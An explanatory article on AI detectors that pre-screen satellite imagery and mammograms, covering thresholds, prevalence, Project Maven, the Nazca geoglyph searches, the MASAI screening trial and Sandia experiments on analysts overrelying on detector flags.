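# Human review of AI-flagged imagery: pre-screening, analyst checking and overreliance

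## What imagery analysts do and where AI enters

Imagery analysts work out what is happening on the ground from pictures taken by satellites, aircraft and drones. Intelligence agencies use imagery analysis to follow armies, inspectors use it to monitor nuclear plants, relief organisations use it to count damaged houses, and environmental agencies use it to find cleared forest. For most of the field's history, people did all the searching. Increasingly, an AI model called a detector first marks the places in an image where a target is likely to be. The target is whatever object or change the analyst is looking for, such as a missile launcher, a burnt village or a new roof. Each mark is called a flag, and an analyst then confirms or rejects it. In pre-screening, the detector examines images before any analyst does, and its output determines what analysts see, in what order or with what marks.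 This saves analysts a lot of searching, but it is less clear whether they still catch the detector's mistakes.

### One image, from collection to report

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, a primer for new analysts that uses a Chinese reactor site as its main example, sets out four steps: establish context, collect imagery, analyse it and draw conclusions. Suppose an analyst is watching a nuclear site where construction may have started. She first learns what the site is for, which buildings stood there last year and what the operator has said in public. Then she orders a new satellite image or finds one in an archive, preferably taken in the same season and from the same angle as an older one, and lays the two side by side.

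The analysis step involves two judgements that are easy to confuse, detection and identification. Detection is noticing that something is there, such as a pale rectangle inside the fence where the older picture shows scrub. Identification is deciding what it is. The rectangle is a concrete foundation, and when a row of large fans appears on it a month later, it looks like a cooling unit. Deciding what the cooling unit means is interpretation, which belongs to the last step. The operator may plan to run the reactor harder or may be replacing worn-out equipment, and the analyst can rarely tell which from the picture alone. She reports what she saw, what she thinks it is, what she thinks it implies, and how sure she is of each.

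How specific an identification must be depends on who will use it. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the American agency for intelligence from imagery and maps, gives a military example in *Sensing the Threat* (2026). For most analysis, she writes, it is enough to know that an object is a tank or a truck. Someone choosing targets for a strike may need to tell a T-72 tank from a T-90. A detector can only learn that distinction from examples labelled with the exact model, and those examples go out of date as armies modify and disguise their equipment.

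Automation is most advanced in detection. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a seminar announcement from the university's AI institute, describes automatic detection of ships, aircraft and railcars as long established. It also describes the signs of nuclear weapons work as so subtle, varied and often deliberately hidden that, in April 2024, no automatic method could determine whether a site was making weapons. In the Stanford group's own experiment, analysts and students compared thermal images from a new commercial satellite with optical images and open-source evidence, and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was now probably running. This was interpretation in the sense above, because the task was to work out what was happening inside the reactor building, not to detect it.

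### Why nobody looks at everything

According to Stanford HAI, commercial high-resolution satellites were imaging millions of square kilometres a day in 2024, while one analyst could review about 100 a day. At that rate, reviewing each million square kilometres once would take 10,000 analysts. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, its public account of its AI work, NGA expects that its data could triple over five to ten years. Pierson writes that sensors now produce more imagery in a day than the whole Cold War enterprise processed in a year. She gives no figures and is arguing for faster adoption of AI, so her comparison is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

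Much of that area is open sea or empty desert that nobody has asked about. Analysts have always had to choose what to look at, usually by keeping a list of known sites and returning to them, which makes them more likely to miss activity elsewhere. NGA distinguishes monitoring known behaviour at known locations from searching for unknown behaviour at unknown ones. A short-staffed office is least able to do the searching by eye.

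Detectors can also help select imagery. As NGA's director, Whitworth told Congress that the agency was applying AI to "quickly triage" a "data deluge" (*Testimony of VADM Frank D Whitworth*). In a later speech published by the agency, he mentioned millions of detections a day and said that NGA was using AI to help sift through those too (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). So there can also be more flags than the available people can check.

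### Four outcomes, a threshold and a rare target

When a detector or a person judges whether an image contains a target, there are four possible outcomes. A hit is reporting a target that is present, and a miss is failing to report a target that is present. A false alarm is reporting a target when there is none, and a correct rejection is reporting no target when there is none.

Most detectors produce a score rather than a yes or no. The threshold is the score above which the detector raises a flag, and lowering it gives fewer misses and more false alarms. How an organisation should set it depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For a given threshold, how likely a flagged image is to contain a target depends on prevalence, the share of all images that contain one. The table shows an imaginary detector's results at three thresholds on 10,000 images, of which 100 contain a target, a prevalence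 of 1 percent.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 73 | 27 | 99 | 9,801 | 42% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 9,405 | 15% |
| Low | 97 | 3 | 1,485 | 8,415 | 6% |

At the middle setting, this detector finds 90 percent of targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of empty images. About 85 percent of its flags are still wrong, because empty images far outnumber those with targets. If 10 percent of the images contained targets, about two-thirds of its flags at the same setting would be right. An analyst who complains that "it's nearly always nothing" may therefore be describing the rarity of targets more than any fault in the detector.

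All three rows of the table give a discriminability of about 2.9. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a detector tells targets from non-targets, whatever the threshold. Images with a target tend to score higher than images without one, but the two groups overlap, and d′ is the distance between their centres in units of their spread. A detector that guessed would have a d′ of zero. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other but doesn't move the groups, so d′ stays the same. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It assumes that both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

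Analysts also have a threshold, the degree of suspicion at which they report a target. An analyst who starts reporting more targets may have become better at detecting them or just less cautious. Experiments on human review therefore need to count false alarms as well as hits, because a rise in hits could come from either change.

### How much people miss without help

Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, measured what people miss without a detector's help. They asked 24 geoinformatics students to mark every small solar panel in aerial photographs of the northern Negev, in Israel, at a resolution of 15 centimetres per pixel. They compared the marks with a reference map that four specialists had fully agreed on. Because an open landscape has no countable set of "empty images", they scored recall, the share of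 real panels that a student marked, and precision, the share of marks that were on a real panel.

For students working alone, the combined score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.89, and precision was 0.05 higher than recall. These figures imply a recall of about 0.87 and a precision of about 0.92, so students working alone missed about 13 percent of the panels, and about 8 percent of their marks were wrong. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues call the share of wrong marks the false positive rate, but that term usually means the share of empty images that are wrongly flagged. The table shows that these two measures can be very different.

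Errors leaned towards misses in every detection condition the researchers tried. Some students worked in threes and settled each panel by majority vote, while others worked in a chain where the second and third person reviewed the first one's marks. Neither arrangement changed recall significantly, though with so few teams a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. If three people each missed 13 percent of panels at random, a majority vote would miss only about 5 percent, so the students seem to have mostly missed the same panels. The researchers suspect these were the shaded and low-contrast ones, and those beside similar-looking objects.

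The students missed more panels than they falsely reported. They rated 84 percent of their marks as high-confidence, which suggests that they marked only what they were sure of. The researchers attribute this caution to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than gains. That explanation is weak, because an overlooked panel is a loss too, and loss aversion could just as well make people mark too much.

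When the same number of panels was scattered over 4 square kilometres instead of 0.15, precision fell by only 0.04 and recall did not change measurably. The extra empty ground created more opportunities for false positives, as with the detector above.

The 13 percent is not a reliable estimate for professional work. The six students with annotation experience, 22 months on average, did no better than the rest, but they were still undergraduates, so their results are weak evidence of how someone who has studied missile bases for a decade would perform. The task was also easier in some ways than real ones often are, because the students knew exactly what they were looking for and that there was plenty of it, and nobody had tried to hide the panels. The tendency to miss things probably does carry over to professional work, and it also worries the people in charge. According to Defense One's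 *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), the threats that he or his analysts might miss kept Whitworth awake at night.

### From photo interpreters to Maven

People have tried to automate this work almost since it began. Pierson's short history starts with the National Photographic Interpretation Center, whose interpreters found the Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. The Center explored early computer methods during the Cold War because its analysts had more satellite film than they could handle. In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers built automatic target recognition, software that matched hand-designed features of a vehicle or an aircraft. A change in weather, lighting or terrain could make it fail, and these failures convinced many analysts that only a person could interpret a complex scene.

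Project Maven broke with that. The US Defense Department set it up in 2017, under Deputy Secretary Bob Work, because drones were recording video faster than anyone could watch it. Maven used deep learning, in which a model learns its features from labelled examples, to find vehicles and equipment in the footage. Pierson credits its success to its narrow aim and to engineers who kept revising the models against live mission data. NGA took over the imagery side of the project in January 2023.

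The name Maven now covers two things that reports often confuse. NGA Maven supplies the detections. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, shows commanders and staff those detections together with a lot of other data. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a five-year contract opened the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands in May 2024. A year later, Whitworth counted 20,000 active users of NGA Maven. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that, according to a senior Pentagon official, the platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had increased demand.

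Use of the Maven Smart System is still spreading. Since 1 October 2026, the Marine Corps has offered accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands covered (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). In November, the Coast Guard included the system in its modernisation plan (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

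Not all of the platform's 100,000 users are imagery analysts, and many may never examine an image. Vincent writes that the data it combines includes troop records, logistics and supply-chain data, as well as object detection in drone video and satellite images. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, adds readiness and budgeting to its uses. This range of uses helps reconcile the user numbers with Pierson's complaint, current to January 2026, that American analysts still mostly scan images, pick out objects and assess change by hand. She wants machines to do the first pass and people to keep making the judgements. Pierson is a former insider and an advocate, but her account is a useful caution against assuming that the changeover is complete.

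### In the loop and on the loop

Officials and manufacturers often answer worries about such systems by saying that a human remains involved, which can mean two different arrangements. A human in the loop must act on a machine's output before it takes effect. For example, a flagged vehicle enters the report only once an analyst has confirmed it. A human on the loop supervises a process that runs by itself, and may intervene. In practice, the difference is that if the person does nothing, the machine's output takes effect only in the second arrangement.

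Pressure for speed pushes from the first towards the second. Whitworth described an Army ambition for units to make a thousand good decisions an hour, choosing and dismissing targets with Maven's help. Separately, he praised a 20-person targeting cell that had matched the performance of one with more than two thousand people in the Iraq war. He did not combine the two figures, but if a 20-person cell made a thousand decisions an hour and each needed one person's attention, each member would have 72 seconds per decision. Someone who confirms targets at that pace is formally in the loop, but it is unclear how much they can check in that time.

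With pre-screening, an analyst's role can differ from image to image. She is in the loop for images the detector flags, since none of them goes further without her. The software files away unflagged images as empty without anyone acting. If she can open those images and sometimes does, she is on the loop for them. If she never sees them, no human is involved, even though they include everything the detector missed.

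## Pre-screening: flagging, ranking and discarding images

Pre-screening takes three forms, which differ mainly in how much they keep from the analyst.

With flagging, the analyst still opens every image, so this method saves the least time. The detector marks some of the images, and the marks may draw her eye away from the rest of the picture. With ranking, software sorts the images by the detector's score, and she starts with those most likely to contain a target. No images are removed, but a target with a low score is near the bottom of the queue, so she reaches it late, when she is probably tired. With discarding, she sees only the images that score above a threshold.

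Ranking software withholds nothing, but images can still go unseen if the analyst runs out of time. Suppose the queue holds 10,000 images and she gets through 1,000 before the next batch arrives. Nobody opens the other 9,000, so the office has in effect discarded them. The threshold is the score of the last image she reached, which nobody chose, and it rises when the week is busy or a colleague is ill. An office that discards images on purpose knows its threshold and can try to estimate what it loses.

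According to BBC Science Focus' *We could soon solve the world's biggest archaeological puzzle*, archaeologists searching for unknown hillforts in England had time to check only 15 percent of their data, in which their model had picked out 384 features that looked like hillforts. The other 85 percent would contain more than 2,000 such features at the same rate, but far fewer if the archaeologists began with the most promising areas.

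Clouds cover more than half the globe at any time, and a common shortcut is to discard, before any detector runs, every image whose cloud cover exceeds a set percentage, even if parts of it are clear. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear safeguards, security in information age requires integrated approach* describes a model that instead marks cloud pixel by pixel, so analysts keep whatever ground is visible.

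### What one more find costs

Software cuts a large satellite image into small squares called tiles. If 20 out of 10,000 tiles contain a target, the prevalence is 0.2 percent. A detector that finds 90 percent of targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of empty tiles will flag 517 tiles, 18 with targets and 499 without, and miss 2 targets. Lowering the detector's threshold until it finds 95 percent of targets also raises the false-alarm rate, in this example to 15 percent. The detector then flags 1,516 tiles, of which 19 contain targets, and misses 1 target.

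In *Detection via Persistence*, a project on satellite monitoring of nuclear sites, Smartt, Lee and colleagues (2019) estimate that a skilled analyst may be able to search only 100 to 250 square kilometres a day. If each tile covers one square kilometre, that is 100 to 250 tiles a day.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles the analyst must check | 517 | 1,516 | 10,000 |
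| Targets among them | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Targets she never sees, if the office discards the rest | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of those tiles with a target | 3.5% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Analyst-days | 2–5 | 6–15 | 40–100 |

The estimates for the two thresholds are probably too high, because a flag shows the analyst where in the tile to look, but the proportions are still informative. At the higher threshold, the analyst checks about 29 tiles for each target. Lowering the threshold adds one target and 999 checks, or four to ten days' work. Targets are about half as frequent in those 999 tiles as in the full set of 10,000, where an analyst opening tiles in random order would meet one about every 500 tiles. They are still more than eight times as frequent as below the lower threshold, where there is one target in 8,484 tiles.

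Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if missing one target does more harm than 998 wasted checks. A relief organisation counting damaged roofs would do better to spend that time on another district, but an inspector looking for an undeclared reactor might consider ten days of checking worthwhile.

Most flags are false at either threshold because targets are rare. A flag multiplies the odds that a tile contains a target by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 at the higher threshold. That is strong evidence, but the odds start at 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499, so a flag raises them only to 18 to 499, which is the 3.5 percent in the table. For half the flags to be right at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.18 percent. At the lower threshold the multiplier is only 6.3, so each flag is weaker evidence.

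The imaginary detector in the previous section found 97 percent of targets at a false-alarm rate of 15 percent, but this one finds only 95 percent. Real detectors can fall short of the bell-curve prediction in this way when a few targets, such as those half covered by cloud, look so unlike the rest that no practical threshold would catch them.

### Object detection and change detection

Pierson writes that computer vision has proved effective for change detection and for monitoring objects over time. These two uses produce different kinds of flags and mistakes.

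An object detector works on one image at a time. If it has been trained on labelled trucks and aircraft, for example, it outputs a location, a class and a score for each likely truck or aircraft in a new image. Analysts can run it on successive images of a place to follow vehicles or ships over time. It can also find a launcher in a place nobody has photographed before, but it is of little use for objects unlike any labelled in its training data.

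Change detection needs at least two images of the same place. Software lines them up so that each pixel covers the same ground, corrects as far as it can for light and haze, and flags the spots where the difference exceeds a threshold. It doesn't need a label for what has appeared, so it can flag a type of building that nobody thought to define a label for. It can also flag a harvested field, fresh snow or a longer shadow. It doesn't flag a launcher that stood in the same spot in both images.

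The baseline for flagging can be a pattern of activity instead of an image. Pierson, drawing on public reporting, describes Chinese systems in the South China Sea that combine satellite images with ships' position signals and coastal sensors, learn the usual pattern of traffic, and flag ships that loiter or change formation.

More frequent imaging produces more flags. Smartt and colleagues obtained six commercial images of an industrial site within 25 hours and had an analyst label the vehicles by hand. The vehicles moved so often that the team decided there was too much data for a person and used a neural network instead, which made 119 detections in one image. The project was preparing for up to 30 images a day, which at a site this busy would produce about 3,500 detections daily, nearly all of ordinary traffic. The team therefore planned to give analysts statistics on the detections so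 they could work out a site's routine, instead of asking them to confirm each vehicle.

### New regions, seasons and sensors

A detector learns which pixel patterns went with which labels in its training images, including patterns that come from the place, season or camera rather than the target. A model trained on pale concrete roofs in a desert may fail on rusty metal ones in a forest. Snow hides the edges of roads, and low winter sun gives sheds long shadows. Images from a different satellite differ in resolution, viewing angle and colour, so a truck that covered 200 pixels in the training images might cover only 50.

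Suppose an office moves the detector from the worked example to a new region without changing the threshold. Its hit rate drops to 70 percent and its false-alarm rate doubles to 10 percent. It now flags 1,012 tiles, 14 of which contain targets, and misses 6 targets instead of 2. The analysts will soon complain about the false alarms, because they have to reject them. They have no such reason to notice the four additional misses, and people are poor at finding missed targets unprompted.

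For nuclear sites, Smartt and colleagues planned to train networks on one type of terrain or one resolution and test them on another. This is the right experiment, but in 2019 it was still a plan. *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation* (Han, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to outline buildings and other structures at well-known nuclear complexes, then tested on images of nuclear facilities from various sources. The model reportedly extracted most of the structures of interest, with some false positives, even in "distinct and complex environments". That is encouraging, but finding buildings is easier than identifying which one matters.

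The choice of imagery can matter as much as the model. *AI-ming backwards*, a paper on the search for ancient sites in Mesopotamia, reports that a model using modern Bing imagery found 4 of 8 sites in a small test. A model that also used photographs from CORONA, an American spy-satellite programme of the Cold War, found 7 of the 8, though that is a difference of only three sites. The older photographs show a landscape that has since partly vanished.

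The usual remedy is to add labelled examples from the new setting, but these are scarce in nuclear work. Oak Ridge's researchers use transfer learning, which first trains a model on a large set of related images so that it needs far fewer labels from the target set. Analysts can supply some of those labels by confirming or rejecting flags.

### Searches with real counts

A team may have to review many flags when targets are rare and examples are few, as in a search for Nazca geoglyphs in Peru. An ancient culture made these figures of people, animals and other things on the desert floor, and researchers had needed almost a century to find 430 of them. *AI-accelerated Nazca survey nearly doubles the number of known figurative geoglyphs* (Sakai, Sakurai and colleagues, 2024) reported 303 more after six months of fieldwork.

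A model used to search for Nazca geoglyphs in Peru divided high-resolution aerial photographs of an area about ten times the size of Manhattan into a grid and gave each square a probability of containing a geoglyph. In Kowatek's *AI discovers hundreds of ancient Nazca drawings in Peruvian desert*, Marcus Freitag of IBM, one of the researchers, explains that this eliminated 98 percent of the imagery and left probabilities for the other 2 percent. The team used these probabilities to rank the remaining images.

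That remainder was still a lot to check, with about 47,000 possible matches according to Good News Network. National Geographic's *How hundreds of mysterious Nasca lines have been uncovered* reports that archaeologists went through the model's suggestions and picked out 1,309 promising sites, or about one in 36. The team then visited as many of these as it could. Of the 303 new geoglyphs, the model had suggested 178 individually. Another 66 belonged to clusters that the model had found, and the archaeologists discovered the other 59 during fieldwork without its help.

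About one flag in 260 led directly to a confirmed geoglyph, although the true share of correct flags may be higher because the researchers did not visit every candidate. This rate is about a ninth of the rate at the higher threshold in the worked example. The search was still clearly worth doing. The researchers spent more than 2,600 hours inspecting photographs and visiting sites, or roughly nine hours for each new geoglyph.

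Estimates of the time saved vary. Freitag estimates that the model sped up screening by a factor of 50, but this figure follows from keeping a fiftieth of the imagery, so it measures pictures skipped more than hours saved. Smithsonian Magazine's *See Newly Discovered Nazca Drawings That Depict Llamas, Human Sacrifices and More* gives a factor of 20 for spotting outlines. Both figures could be right for their own steps, but neither covers the whole job, in which human checking took most of the effort.

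The model did not individually suggest 125 of the new geoglyphs, or 41 percent. People found them because they were already in the desert, often beside something the model had found. This kind of fieldwork reveals what the model missed near the places it flagged, but provides much less evidence about the 98 percent of imagery that the team set aside.

In *Peru's Nasca Lines*, Ávalos reported in November 2025 that AI-assisted work had found more than 500 new figures and that more than 500 possible locations still awaited a field visit. Any geoglyphs at those locations will probably still be there next year, but an intelligence office with the same backlog would lose finds, because a target such as a mobile missile launcher may move within hours.

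A detector that misses many targets can still be useful if the targets are clustered. *Beyond the Greater Angkor Region* tested a model that looks for ancient reservoirs in satellite images of the Angkorian world. It found only a quarter to a third of them, about as many as a student would, but with far fewer false alarms than the students in the test. The reservoirs lie around temples, so an expert who confirms one knows where to look for the others. The researchers project from the test that this could cut expert time by as much as 90 percent, but they did not measure the saving. A detector that misses two-thirds of its targets would be a poor basis for discarding images if the targets stood alone.

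Pre-screening is already used in nuclear verification, but its yield is harder to judge. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states have declared all their nuclear activities, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* confirms that machine learning already helps the agency process satellite imagery. Oak Ridge also lists manipulated satellite imagery among the risks, which was not a concern for the Nazca team. Han and colleagues expect their structure detector to reduce analysts' workload substantially, but a count of structures found gives little indication of how many flags an inspector would have to reject for each undeclared activity.

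### A randomised trial of pre-screening

None of these searches had a control group, a second team covering the same ground without a detector, but a breast screening trial did. Radiologists reading mammograms (breast X-rays) also look for rare targets in many mostly empty images. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each examination. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether a detector could do part of this reading.

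Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists knew the risk score from the start, but they read the images without the marks before turning the marks on. If the system failed to produce a score, the examination went to standard double reading.

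This combines flagging and ranking. No examination was discarded in the sense used here, because at least one radiologist looked at every one.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, found that screening detected 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the control group. The groups were almost the same size, and the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False alarms, in which women were called back but did not have cancer, were nearly equal at 772 and 765. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI-supported group, 44 percent fewer than the 109,692 in the control group.

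An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women shows how well the score separated the examinations. The table gives the AI-supported group's results from *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues.

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists reading each | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
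|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

In the top row, skipping the low-risk examinations would have saved about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed 6 of 244 cancers. At 50 examinations an hour, the pace that Lång and colleagues assume, radiologists spent about 100 hours reading low-risk examinations for each of those six cancers. That seems to support discarding, but the six are only the cancers that radiologists found. They knew the score was low as they read, and if that made them less suspicious, they may have overlooked others.

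The researchers gave the radiologists the scores hoping that a low-risk score would make a reader slower to raise a false alarm, and that a high-risk score would make her slower to dismiss a real cancer. In the terms of the previous section, each reader would shift her threshold to suit the prevalence. The trial's totals are consistent with this idea but don't establish it. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that her team is now running the same AI on the control group's images, which would let the team compare readers on examinations of equal risk.

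The radiologists were told to call back every woman whose risk score was in roughly the top 1 percent, unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They called back only 39 percent of these women. Calling back all of them would have produced many more false alarms.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. They followed the women for interval cancers, which screening failed to find and doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 percent more interval cancers, so AI-supported reading met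 their standard for being no worse than double reading. The data don't establish Allegretto's claim that it reduced interval cancers by 12 percent, because the confidence interval also includes an increase.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced within two years. The next screening round would have caught some of them, perhaps at a worse stage, and others may never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

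How a hospital fits the detector into its workflow also seems to matter. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI's 29 percent increase in detection with the results of two other prospective studies. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of two radiologists with AI changed detection by only about 4 percent. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist reads each examination, AI support raised detection by 14 percent. The reviewers average the three results but advise against using the average, because the studies addressed different questions. More evidence will come from a 30-site trial that England launched in November 2026, which The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes as the largest yet.

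### From mammograms to satellite images

Matching human effort to the score should carry over to imagery review. Cancer prevalence in MASAI was around half a percent, low enough that most of a detector's flags are false, yet its radiologists found more cancers without raising more false alarms. As in MASAI, an imagery office could assign two analysts to high-scoring tiles and one to low-scoring tiles, and send any image the detector cannot process to a person instead of the archive.

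The 44 percent saving is much less likely to carry over, because it came from removing the second radiologist from examinations with scores below 10. An office where one analyst looks at each image has no second reading to remove. It could only save as much by leaving images unseen, which MASAI did not test. If an office already looks at only a small part of its imagery, a detector mostly extends the search, so it makes sense to compare using the detector with leaving the rest of the area unexamined.

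Satellite images also vary more than the mammograms in MASAI, where every woman had standard views taken on one make of machine. The developers of Transpara had used more than 200,000 examinations to train and test it, including over 10,000 cancers with labels based on biopsies. The radiologists were mostly experienced, and even so Hernström and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to other screening programmes. Satellite images come from many sensors, at many angles and in all weathers, and there are often few confirmed examples of the target. An adversary who learns about the detector may also camouflage the target, a problem that doesn't arise with tumours.

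Finally, the MASAI researchers could count missed cancers, because a woman whose cancer was missed was likely to develop symptoms, and her diagnosis then appeared in a registry they could search. No registry records the launchers and undeclared buildings that analysts miss, and some are never found. To get a comparable figure, an office would have to hide known targets among its images or pay people to search a random sample of the images the detector discarded. In the worked example, the 9,483 unflagged tiles contain two targets, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain neither.

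## Checking flagged items and finding what the detector missed

An analyst reviewing a detector's output has to judge whether each flagged object is a target and search the rest of the imagery for targets the detector missed. Judging a flag is usually quick, because she knows where to look and has only one object to assess. Searching the unflagged areas is as slow as it would be without a detector, and experiments suggest that people do it less well when a detector has already processed the image.

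### Why searching fails more often than checking

In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, a paper on nuclear inspection from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. A person can reject a false alarm by looking inside the box the detector has drawn, but to catch a miss she has to search the whole image without knowing whether it contains anything, and she may fail even if she tries hard.

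A search also has no clear end when the image contains no target. The analyst has to decide when she has looked enough, and people keep poor track of where they have looked. According to *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, viewers who had just examined a scene for three seconds were no better at marking where their eyes had rested than at guessing.

*Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* estimates that radiologists inspect only about half of a mammogram before reporting that it is clear, and that 24 to 36 percent of the lesions they miss are in areas they never searched. The rest are in areas they did search, so getting analysts to search the whole image would address only some of the misses.

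### Five experiments with simulated flags

The most detailed evidence on both jobs comes from another Sandia paper, *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024). Participants searched for a letter T in grey, cloudy images that each held ten shapes. The target T had an exactly centred crossbar, while the other shapes, called Ls, had a crossbar slightly off centre. Any shape could be turned on its side or upside down. Participants viewed 120 images, 72 of them with a target, and clicked "target present" or "target absent" for each without being told whether they were right.

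In four of the five experiments, a blue box surrounded the shape that a machine learning model had supposedly picked out. The researchers placed the boxes themselves, without a model, so they could control exactly how often the "detector" was wrong and in what way. It could box an L in an image with no T (a false alarm), leave a T unboxed (a miss), or box an L while a T sat elsewhere in the image. Participants knew that the boxes might be wrong.

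| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Detector accuracy | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (no boxes) | – | 37 |
| 2 | How often the boxes were right | 50–95% | 208 |
| 3 | The mix of misses and false alarms | 70–90% | 587 |
| 4 | Which images the instructions called most important | 70–90% | 303 |
| 5 | Which detector errors the instructions warned about | 70–90% | 300 |

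Without boxes, participants classified 80 percent of the images correctly and found about 74 percent of the Ts. When they saw boxes in Experiment 2, their overall accuracy rose steadily as the detector became more accurate, from 87 percent when the boxes were right half the time to 97 percent when the boxes were right 95 percent of the time.

The gain came from images where the detector was right, on which participants made almost no mistakes. When the detector missed a T, they did worse than people who were never shown boxes, finding 66 percent of these Ts with a 70 percent accurate detector and 52 percent with a 90 percent accurate one. They handled false alarms much better, rejecting 94 and 89 percent of them respectively.

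In some groups of Experiment 3, the detector made only one kind of error.

| Detector accuracy | False alarms that participants rejected | Misses that participants caught |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 48% |
| 80% | 74% | 43% |
| 90% | 64% | 37% |

With a 90 percent accurate detector that made only misses, participants caught 37 percent of the targets it missed, half the rate at which unaided people found targets. The effect on a conscientious searcher is probably smaller, because the data may include people who never searched. Matzen and colleagues dropped anyone who scored below 60 percent overall. In Experiment 1 they dropped 21 of 58 people, most of whom had been clicking more or less at random. But when the detector's boxes were right 90 percent of the time, someone who copied them without searching would have scored about 90 percent and stayed in the data. Still, copying is part of what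 the experiment was meant to measure, since the boxes made it possible to do well without searching.

The averages also obscure a split between participants. Most of those who saw only false alarms rejected all or most of them, but some accepted nearly every one. Five of roughly 30 people did so with the 70 percent accurate detector, and 11 of roughly 30 did with the 90 percent accurate one.

Response times suggest two different failures. People who accepted a false alarm answered faster than people who rejected it, presumably because they hadn't looked inside the box. People who overlooked an unmarked T spent about as long on the image as those who found it. A supervisor could therefore use response times to spot an analyst who accepts flags without checking them, but not one who searches and misses a target.

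When the detector boxed an L and missed the target, a T, a participant who trusted the box answered "target present" and was marked correct. At 90 percent accuracy, correct answers to these images came faster than wrong ones, which suggests that some people were right by luck. The same could happen with a satellite tile where the detector flags a water tank and misses a launcher. An office that scores its analysts by tile would count it as a hit if an analyst confirmed the flag on the tank.

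### Whether better detectors make people less careful

The Sandia results are mixed on whether people check less as the detector improves, though they are often read as showing that people do. In Experiment 2, participants rejected fewer false alarms with the 95 percent accurate detector than with the 50 percent one. That difference was statistically significant, but the declines in the table above were not. When two-thirds of the errors were misses, participants caught 46 percent of the misses at 70 percent accuracy and 26 percent at 90 percent, a significant drop. When two-thirds were false alarms, the share of false alarms they rejected rose from 58 to 89 percent. Experiments 4 and 5 showed no effect of detector accuracy on how many misses people caught.

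Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. A 90 percent accurate detector makes few errors in 120 images, and in several groups each person saw only four misses and four false alarms. The gap between the two kinds of error is much more consistent. The paper reports results for 30 groups that saw both kinds at 70, 80 or 90 percent accuracy, and in every group the share of false alarms that participants rejected was larger than the share of misses they caught.

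A more accurate detector also leaves fewer missed targets for people to find. In the groups where the detector's only errors were misses, the 70 percent accurate detector missed 36 Ts, and participants overlooked about 19 of them. The 90 percent accurate detector missed 12, and participants overlooked about eight. Participants caught a smaller share of the misses with the more accurate detector, but fewer targets were missed by both.

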